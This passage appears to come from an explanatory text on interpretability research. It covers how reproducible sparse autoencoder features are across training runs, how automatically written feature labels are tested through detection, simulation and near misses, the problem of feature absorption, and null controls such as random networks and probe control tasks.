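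### Matching the features of two runs

The features of two runs come in different orders, so comparing them takes several steps:

1. Train again and change only one thing, such as the seed, the data or the number of latents.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between each feature in one run and each feature in the other. For directions of length 1, this means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. The result is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.
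3. Pair the features one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm is a standard way to do this.
4. Report the share of pairs above a cut-off, often 0.7, alongside the share expected by chance.

Suppose the first run has features A, B and C, the second has P, Q and R, and the similarities are as follows:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
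| B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The best one-to-one pairing is A with P, B with Q and C with R. Only the first pair passes 0.7, so the matched share is one third. If each feature could simply take its nearest neighbour, both A and B would match P, and the share would be two thirds. In large SAEs the two rules usually give nearly the same result. The cut-off matters more, because directions with a similarity of 0.7 are still about 45° apart. (For principal components, the sign of the similarity doesn't matter, and components with nearly equal variance can swap places or mix.)

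Random directions almost never pass this cut-off. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given feature has a similarity of only about 0.14. Beating random directions is too easy a test, though, because activations are far from evenly spread and any SAE trained on them will favour certain directions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) set a fairer chance level by also training SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few features returned reliably for that copy, whereas a large share did for the real GPT-2.

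### How many SAE features return

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, with similarities of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical run's latents had appeared in no other run.

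Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature returned in the other runs. With 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time, about 52% of features returned in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% returned in at most 5%. On average, a feature returned in 75% of the other runs, which is also the share of features that two typical runs have in common. This is much higher than the 42% for Pythia, but the GPT-2 SAEs were half the size and only their decoder directions had to match. Longer training helped up to a point, but about 8% of features still almost never returned after 10 billion tokens.

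Changing the number of latents alters the features in more systematic ways. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller SAE generally improved its reconstructions, so the smaller SAE had been missing information.

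Other latents in larger SAEs are narrower versions of existing ones, which is called feature splitting. In one example from Anthropic, a latent for base64 (a way of writing computer data as text) split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Latents can also combine. For coloured shapes, a small SAE might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, while a larger one has nine, one for each combination, such as blue squares. The larger set is sparser because a blue square activates one latent instead of two, but it no longer has a separate latent for "blue".

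To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the directions of 49,152 latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. On average, the parts accounted for 55% of the variance in the original directions, so the breakdown is far from complete. Still, the example shows that "Einstein" can be one feature or several, depending on the size of the SAE. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

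### SAEs that behave alike but contain different features

Researchers often judge an SAE by how well the language model works with its reconstructions, but this is little evidence of whether its features are reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million, using four SAE designs and three language models. One of their measures is 1 if the reconstructions preserve all of the model's ability to predict text, and 0 if they are no better than setting the activations to zero. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the average number of active latents, scored only 0.007 lower on average with 5 million tokens than with 500 million.

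The features themselves were much less similar. For each latent, the researchers checked whether its encoder weights and decoder direction matched the same latent in the 500-million-token SAE, and then whether both similarities exceeded 0.7.

| SAE design | Training tokens | Same partner | Same partner, similarity above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
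| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| Standard ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| Standard ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Having the same partner is weak evidence on its own that a feature has come back. In one such pair, with a similarity of about 0.5, one latent responded to medical words, particularly about cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

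More data clearly helps, but these figures don't show how much it can improve agreement, because Ghosh and colleagues didn't compare two 500-million-token runs with different seeds. Two of the three matched pairs they describe also occupy the same numbered position in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights, so they probably shared a starting point, and new seeds might produce even less agreement. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a smaller sample will eventually lead to the same features as the full data, but only if training succeeds and there is just one best set of features, ignoring their order. The test-score example violates the second condition no matter how many students take part.

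### Whether unstable features are still useful

An SAE feature can be useful for some purposes even if it never appears in another run. One of Paulo and Belrose's latents responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. It had no real counterpart in the second run, but its description predicted fairly well which new texts would activate it. Someone who wants to find such citations can use it whether or not another SAE contains it.

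But most unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable features and, separately, sets of unstable features. They made the unstable sets four times as large because unstable features activate less often. Removing the unstable sets still did much less damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Unstable features were also more likely than stable ones to be about spelling rather than meaning. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

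Unstable features can still span a subspace that is stable across runs. Suppose a concept occupies a plane, as the circle of weekdays does, and one SAE covers the plane with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°. A second SAE uses 60°, 180° and 300°. Each direction is 60° from its nearest counterpart, a similarity of 0.5, so the matched share is zero even though both SAEs have found the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features of one run lay largely in the same subspace as those of other runs, and that subspace had fewer effective dimensions than the one for stable features. They saw the same pattern in artificial data where some of the true features shared a plane, though this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. So when individual features don't match, it's worth checking whether groups of them span the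 same subspace.

Instability is a bigger problem for claims about what a network lacks. An auditor who finds no latent for deception in one SAE might have found one with another seed. If such a latent appears in 30% of runs, five independent runs have an 83% chance of producing it at least once. To combine runs, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features that returned most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features.

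### Why a stable feature can still be an artefact

Features can match across runs because of the method rather than the data. A program that ignored its data and always returned the same thousand directions would have a perfect matched share. Real methods are less extreme, but they also have biases that are the same in every run. PCA finds waves in one set of random walks after another, and an SAE that can lower its loss by merging "blue" and "square" may well merge them whatever the seed.

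*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each SAE design can only find concepts with certain shapes. Standard ReLU SAEs assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from everything else. Top-k SAEs assume that concepts lie in different directions and have the same number of dimensions. When the researchers tested SAEs on concepts that broke these assumptions, the SAEs systematically missed them. Retraining the same design with a new seed doesn't correct this kind of error.

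Choosing the most stable method can make the features worse. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, only 0.3% of a standard ReLU SAE's features were unstable, but it left 16.7% of the variance in GPT-2's activations unexplained. A top-k SAE with similar sparsity left 10.8% unexplained, although about 10% of its features were unstable.

Runs can also agree because they started from the same seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the SAEs in its public Gemma Scope collection did so. Similar latents in two of those SAEs are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

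A more demanding check changes the method as well as the seed. If an SAE and a method with different assumptions find the same direction, it is less likely to be an artefact of either method. A failure to match is harder to interpret, because the second method may be unable to represent a concept with that structure. Both methods can also pick up the same quirk from the same texts, so at least one repeat run should use texts from another source.

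## Naming a learned feature and testing the name

A feature that recurs across runs still needs a name. People usually write this name, or label, by looking at the inputs that activate the feature most and describing what they have in common. The label is a hypothesis that can fail in two ways. The feature may activate on inputs that don't fit the label, or it may not activate on inputs that do. Looking only at the inputs that activate the feature most can't reveal the second kind of failure.

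### How features get their labels

A person can label a feature by reading its strongest examples, but a large SAE has far too many latents for that. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 do the reading and published labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a version for SAE latents:

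1. Run the model on a large sample of text (they used 10 million tokens) and record where each latent activates.
2. Show a language model 40 short passages that activate the latent, with the activating words marked, and ask for a concise description.
3. Give the description to a language model that acts as a judge, and measure how well it can predict the latent's behaviour from the description alone.

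The resulting labels vary in precision. With a label about feminine pronouns and words for women, the judge correctly sorted 95% of passages into those that activated the latent and those that didn't. Another label begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which fits almost any sentence, and the judge got only 68% right.

The second step would have cost about $200 for a million latents at 2024 prices. Testing costs far more, at about $5,900 for the cheaper of the two main kinds of test and $187,000 for the most expensive version of the other, so the labels in a public database may be untested. In Neuronpedia, a widely used database, the explanation for one latent of Qwen3.5-4B contains the labelling model's working notes instead of a label. It begins "Let's analyze the provided lists to find a pattern for the neuron's behavior".

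The choice of examples affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest examples were concise and specific but predicted weaker activations poorly. Labels based on examples of all strengths covered more of the latent's behaviour, but some were too broad to be useful. OpenAI improved its labels' scores by asking GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples, then revising each label based on the neuron's activations on them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that automates this kind of work by proposing, refining and ranking several hypotheses about a latent.

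### When every top example fits

Suppose a latent activates on 200 of 10,000 passages. The 20 passages that activate it most strongly are all apologies, so a researcher labels it "apologies". Someone then reads all 10,000 passages, without seeing the activations, and finds that 500 are apologies.

| | Apology | No apology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent activates | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Latent is silent | 320 | 9,480 | 9,800 |
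| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The latent's precision, the share of its activations that fit the label, is 180/200 = 0.90. Its recall, the share of apologies that activate it, is only 180/500 = 0.36. The latent is probably responding to the word "sorry". The 20 exceptions might then be phrases such as "a sorry state", and the 320 missed apologies might use other words, such as "we regret the error". Reading all 200 activating passages would reveal the exceptions, but not the missed apologies.

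Many researchers, including the research group EleutherAI, treat the label as the predictor and the latent's activity as the thing to predict, which swaps precision and recall. By this definition, the label "apologies" has a precision of 0.36 and a recall of 0.90, and counts as too broad. A reader who compares scores from different papers needs to know which definition each one uses. Here, precision and recall refer to the latent as a detector of the concept, unless stated otherwise.

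Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires finding the concept in passages that don't activate the latent. A random sample of 200 such passages would contain six or seven apologies on average. The researcher would estimate recall at 0.48 if the sample happened to contain four, but at 0.29 if it contained nine. A more efficient method is to collect apologies from other sources, such as letters of complaint and the replies to them, and count how many activate the latent. This measures recall only for the kinds of apologies collected, so the collection has to be varied.

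### Detection, simulation and writing new text

The cheapest common test is detection, in which a judge reads the label and a set of new passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used a typical design, with 50 passages that activate the feature, spread over the whole range of activation strengths, and 50 that don't. Labelling and testing 540 features cost about $50, of which $45 was for the tests.

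In a variant called fuzzing, the judge sees passages with particular words marked and decides whether the right ones are marked. A label that names the right words but misses their context can do well at fuzzing and badly at detection, so both tests are worth running. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted passages of text. The rank correlation with these ratings was highest for fuzzing, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

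Simulation requires more detailed predictions. The judge uses the label to predict how strongly the feature will activate on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Suppose the real activations on the four words "Oh so sorry Tom" are 0, 0, 6 and 0, and the judge predicts 0, 3, 6 and 0. The correlation is 0.87. Doubling the predictions to 0, 6, 12 and 0 would give the same score, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

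A label can also score well in simulation despite many errors if the test concentrates on passages that activate the feature. For a typical SAE latent, these make up less than 0.01% of all text. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the GPT-2 XL labels more strictly. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. Even for the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 itself rated as well explained, they found that only 64% of the predicted activations occurred.

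The third test is to write new text that should activate the feature if the label is right. If it does, that is good evidence that the label doesn't just reflect a quirk of the passages it came from. But a writer given the label "apologies" will probably use the word "sorry" and get strong activations, so the test can easily miss that the feature fails to activate on many other apologies. In a better version, the writer expresses the concept in many different forms, also writes similar texts that lack it, and counts how many of each activate the feature. The writer should also work from the label alone, because someone who sees the activations and keeps revising can find text that activates the feature strongly even if the label is wrong.

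A feature that fails all these tests may still have a simple meaning, because the label may describe the wrong end of it. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it are hard to summarise, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection. The neuron that Shone and Dunlap found to add "John" to the output is a similar case. (How researchers test a feature's effect on the output is a separate matter.)

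### Random text or near misses

A detection score depends heavily on which silent passages the test includes. Suppose a judge that identifies apologies perfectly tests the latent on 50 activating passages and 50 random silent ones. Since 90% of the activating passages are apologies, the judge classifies 45 of them correctly. Only 320 of the 9,800 silent passages, or 3.3%, contain an apology, so the judge classifies roughly 48 of the 50 silent ones correctly. The detection accuracy is 93%, even though the latent misses 64% of all apologies.

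If the 50 passages that don't activate the feature are instead near misses that all contain apologies, the judge wrongly predicts an activation for every one. Accuracy then falls to 45%, which is worse than guessing.

An example that EleutherAI takes from earlier research shows which mistakes each kind of passage can expose. A latent activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose 30 of the 50 activating passages contain "don't stop" and the other 20 contain "won't stop". None of the random passages contain "stop", and the near misses contain it in other phrases, such as "bus stop".

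| Label | Accuracy with random text | Accuracy with near misses |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 100% | 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 80% | 80% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% |

Testing on random text can't distinguish the first label from the correct one. The variety of the *activating* passages reveals that the second label is too narrow. If the researcher had used only the strongest examples and these all contained "don't stop", the second label would have scored 100% in both columns.

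Near misses can come from a keyword search, from texts that activate similar features, or from asking a language model for counterexamples. None of these methods is standard, and Paulo and colleagues list the choice of silent passages among the parts of their method that need more work. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers used the same kind of silent passages. Random text is enough to check whether a label is roughly about the right subject, but anyone who wants to use the feature as a detector also needs near misses.

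### Finding the word that doesn't belong

Researchers faced the same problem with topic models long before SAEs. A topic model sorts the vocabulary of a collection of documents into topics, in which certain words have high probability. People used to read a topic's top few words, such as "artist, exhibition, gallery, museum, painting", and decide that the topic was about art.

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, used a task called word intrusion to test whether topics had recognisable themes. They took a topic's five most probable words and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. Eight people tried to pick out the intruder from the six shuffled words. Most people can see that "apple" doesn't belong with "dog, cat, horse, pig, cow". If the topic has no recognisable theme, people have to guess, and about one in six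 will be right.

The test requires no label, so a fluent description can't make an incoherent topic seem coherent. One topic from *New York Times* articles included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's top words.

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 or 150 topics, on newspaper articles and on Wikipedia. The correlated topic model, which allows topics to occur together, was usually the best at predicting the words of unseen documents. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, it gave a typical unseen word about 4% more probability than latent Dirichlet allocation did. But it did worst when people looked for intruders. Models that predicted better tended to have less readable topics.

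Near misses may explain part of this result. Chang and colleagues suggest that the correlated model's intruders may sometimes have come from closely related topics, which would have made them harder to spot. However, they found a similar pattern in a second test, in which people saw the beginning of a document and four topics and had to pick the topic that didn't belong. For the correlated model, better prediction again went with worse agreement between people and the model. So a good statistical fit, or a low reconstruction error in an SAE, is no substitute for checking whether people can recognise the features.

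### Goodfire's labels for neurons

The most ambitious recent test of labels is by Tigges and colleagues of Goodfire, who published it in November 2026 as part of the case that single neurons are readable. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model described earlier. AI agents ran experiments on its neurons and wrote a description of each one, and a judge model then used the descriptions in all three kinds of test:

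- Detection: the judge predicted whether a neuron would activate on a passage with 95% accuracy, against random text.
- Simulation: the judge predicted a neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the real activations recovered 73% of the damage that removing the neuron does to the model's output, as a share of the most that could be recovered.
- Writing: text written from the descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

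The detection result shows that the descriptions contain a lot of information about the neurons. But the apology latent would score 93% on the same kind of test, so a description could score 95% even if its neuron fails to activate on most examples of the concept in its label. The score is also a poor guide to how the description would perform on ordinary text, where strong activations are rare. Suppose a neuron activates strongly on one passage in 1,000, and the judge misclassifies 5% of the passages that strongly activate it and 5% of those that don't. In a million passages, the judge would pick out 950 of the 1,000 that strongly activate the neuron and 49,950 that don't, so fewer than 2% of its picks would be correct.

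The simulation test is stricter than a correlation because the predicted activations have to work inside the model, so their size matters as well as their pattern. The 73% is a share of the recoverable damage, not the total damage. If removing a neuron raised the model's error by 0.010 and the best possible simulation could undo 0.008 of that, a score of 73% would mean undoing 0.0058, or 58% of the total.

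The simulation also covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues find that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, and that these are also the easiest to describe. It therefore makes sense to focus on them when explaining what a neuron usually does, but an auditor worried about rare behaviour has less reason to ignore the rest. A test on a few dozen passages could also easily miss rare meanings among the strong activations. For example, one neuron in the study is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

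The writing test shows that a description can lead to the neuron's most extreme activations. It doesn't show that all text of that kind activates the neuron, or that nothing else does.

A capable agent might find a usable description for almost anything, so the 95% and 73% figures would be stronger evidence for neurons in particular if descriptions of random directions did much worse on the same tests. Tigges and colleagues used random directions as a baseline in their analysis of the roles that neurons play in the model's computations, which is a separate question from how well descriptions predict activations. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

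### One neuron, three meanings

A label can pass a test on new passages and still fail on a new kind of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this with BERT, an early language model from Google. They gave it sentences from four sources and looked at the ten from each source that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

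Each set suggests a clear label, and held-out sentences from the same source would probably support it. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. The researchers give two main reasons. Sentences from different sources occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so each source's most extreme sentences in any direction come from a different region. Within each region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the most extreme ones often have something in common even if the direction has no meaning. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the top-sentence sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences.

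Some of BERT's directions do have a stable meaning, but finding them requires comparing several sources. The researchers counted how often common words appeared as a neuron's activation increased. Within any one source, the frequency rose or fell steadily for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. For 1.9% of pairs, it did so in all four sources, which is far more than chance would produce.

BERT's "neurons" in this study were also entries in its final output for a whole sentence, not the units inside a layer that Tigges and colleagues examined. As explained earlier, there is less reason to expect such entries to mean anything on their own. The result therefore doesn't refute the newer work, but it shows why the choice of test texts matters. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks Goodfire which texts it used and lists several kinds that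 would be a harder test, including gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. These requests are reasonable because people want to understand models partly to predict what they will do in unfamiliar situations.

The choice of texts determines which features can get a label. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the latents in one large SAE for Gemma 2 9B never activated in their 10 million tokens. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated. It is therefore better to write the label from one source and test it on others, including the kind of text people will use it on.

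### Why "starts with S" misses "short"

Some failures remain even when the texts are varied and the label looks exactly right. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied SAE latents that appear to detect the first letter of a word. They chose this concept because a program can check it for every word, which makes recall easy to measure.

One latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B activates on words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall (2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)), is 0.81. The apology latent's would be 0.51. But the S latent does not activate on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a probe trained on the same activations identifies its first letter.

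For the word "short", a latent that responds to variants of "short" supplies the "starts with S" direction in place of the main latent. Its cosine similarity with the probe's "starts with S" direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activates on "short" about five times as strongly as the main latent does on other words, so it contributes about as much of that direction. When the researchers removed this component from the "short" latent, switching the latent off no longer had much effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

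This is absorption, the same fault that can stop a latent for dogs from activating on poodles, and the sparsity penalty causes it. When "short" appears, one latent that covers both the word and its first letter incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones, just as it does when an SAE merges two concepts that nearly always occur together. Here, though, many other words also start with S, so the SAE keeps the general latent for that letter, but that latent doesn't activate on "short".

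Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy SAE with four known features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made a feature present in 5% of inputs appear only alongside another present in 25%. The latent for the more common feature stopped activating when the rarer one was present, so it activated on 20% of inputs instead of 25%, a recall of 0.8. Its precision was still perfect, because every input that activated it fit the label.

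Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with more latents or greater sparsity, and changing these settings didn't remove it. The measure used probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates.

Absorption is harder to repair than ordinary feature splitting. In one SAE, lowercase and uppercase L had separate latents, and a classifier that used both recognised words that start with L much better than a classifier that used only one. With absorption, the missing cases may be scattered among many latents for particular words, so adding one or two more latents doesn't recover them.

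To look for absorption, a researcher can train a probe on labelled examples of the concept, list the cases that the probe recognises and the latent misses, and see which other latents activate on them. If the same narrow latents keep appearing and their directions partly match the probe's, absorption is the likely cause. This procedure needs labelled examples, which are easy to produce for first letters. For a concept such as deception, people have to collect the examples themselves, and the search will find missed cases only among the kinds of deception they thought to include.

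## Comparing learned features with random ones

Suppose a label predicts when a latent will activate with 90% accuracy. This is good evidence that the latent means something if meaningless features score about 55% on the same test, but almost no evidence if they score 88%. To find out, researchers use a null control, a feature known to carry no meaning, and put it through the same test. A score counts as evidence of meaning only if null controls score clearly lower. (Shuffling the outcome column in a search for formulas applies the same principle.)

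Méloux and colleagues named their paper after a null control from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotional situations, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Correcting for this would have removed the false result in the salmon, but it isn't enough for neural networks. A network with random weights still passes on information about its input, so its features can predict far better than chance, even on new data, although the network has learned nothing.

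### A task that only memory can solve

A powerful probe may learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They used ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its activations, choosing from 45 tags. They then built a control task:

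1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context. "Run" might always count as an adverb, both in "a run" and in "they run".
3. Train the same kind of probe on the random tags and test it on new sentences.

These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define

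selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is little evidence of what ELMo has learned about grammar. Reducing it to 10 units made it much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to limit such probes, didn't help.

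Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words, which helps with both tasks. A probe on an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings (the numbers that represent each word before the model processes its context) reached 96.3% accuracy, with a selectivity of 20.6. Because that accuracy is only 0.3 points below the second layer's, accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing.

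But low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe has memorised the answer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based method that scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This small gap made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although the other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags is due to the probe alone. This objection is fair because the probe has to get the word's identity from the activations, and some activations make this easier than others.

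A probe that reads something correlated with the property would also do much better on real labels than on random ones, so high selectivity doesn't establish that the activations encode the property itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, overinterprets high selectivity by taking it to indicate that they do.

A control task is only useful if it preserves the shortcut that the probe might be taking. When a probe predicts parts of speech, that shortcut is recognising the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning.

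The study used two controls. One gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual states. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, with an average gain in AUC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must detect something besides position.

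### Readable features in networks that have learned nothing

Another null control keeps the task and randomises the network. Méloux and colleagues trained probes to distinguish positive from negative film reviews using BERT's activations, then repeated this with 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. The p-value is calculated with the same formula as for shuffled outcomes, so it can be as low as 0.048 even with only 20 random networks.

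Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a large margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies, except for parts of speech, where only the middle layers did. The other layers can still contain information about grammar, because much of it is available from the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers. The comparison measures only what the trained network adds to that information.

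The same problem affects SAEs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of them. In some versions they replaced all the weights with noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In others they kept the trained word embeddings, or used the model as it was before training. They also tried a harsher control, in which they gave the trained model new noise in place of a word's embedding each time the word appeared.

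A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE and took the fuzzing test, in which it judged whether the right words were marked. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations also often failed to separate trained networks from random ones.

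One measure, token entropy, did separate trained models from random ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated it most and calculated how widely its activation was spread over different tokens. If pᵢ is the share that falls on token i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A latent that responds only to "cat" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In random models it stayed low, because most latents responded to one or a few tokens. The fuzzing test doesn't detect this difference, because "the word 'cat'" is an accurate label for a latent that detects that word. High entropy doesn't prove that a latent is meaningful, since the noise control also had high entropy.

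Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the readable latents in random networks. One is that language already has a sparse structure, which random networks preserve. If a word's embedding is x = Dz, where z is a list of concept values, most of them zero, and D contains the concepts' directions, then multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change but z stays the same, so an SAE can still look for its sparse values. The other explanation is that random networks amplify sparse structure or create it. In small simulations, an untrained network made its outputs look sparser than its inputs, even when the inputs were noise. Heap and colleagues found some support for both explanations and left open which matters more in language models.

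Random networks do much worse on tests of information that individual words don't reveal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on a model trained on lists of chess moves. The researchers knew the true position of every piece, so they could check whether SAE latents matched facts about the board. The best SAEs scored 0.85 for reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for SAEs trained on a random version of the model. The scores for how well single latents matched individual facts were 0.48 and 0.11. Even so, probes could recover a few facts from a random network. They scored 0.89 for whether a player could still castle, because this is correlated with the number of moves played.

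### Recovering 3,200 known features

Training an SAE on a random network shows what it finds when the model has learned nothing. Another test is to give an SAE data with known features and count how many it recovers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as features, and made each artificial activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, to match the data. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

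When every feature was equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to recover the features.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of inputs and the rarest in about one in 300,000. According to the latest version of the paper, whose figures differ from those first published in February 2026, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common.

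The frequencies help explain how both figures can be true. With this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, so an SAE can explain much of the variance without learning any of the rest. It can also approximate the rare features by combining directions that don't match any of them.

These percentages don't carry over to language models. The features in the simulation occur independently, unlike real concepts, and TopK's advantage disappeared when Korznikov and colleagues used real activations. But the simulation supports the earlier warning against judging an SAE's features by its reconstructions.

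### SAEs with frozen parts

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that couldn't learn certain parts. They used three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: each latent's direction is random and stays fixed. Training adjusts the encoder, which determines when the latent activates.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.
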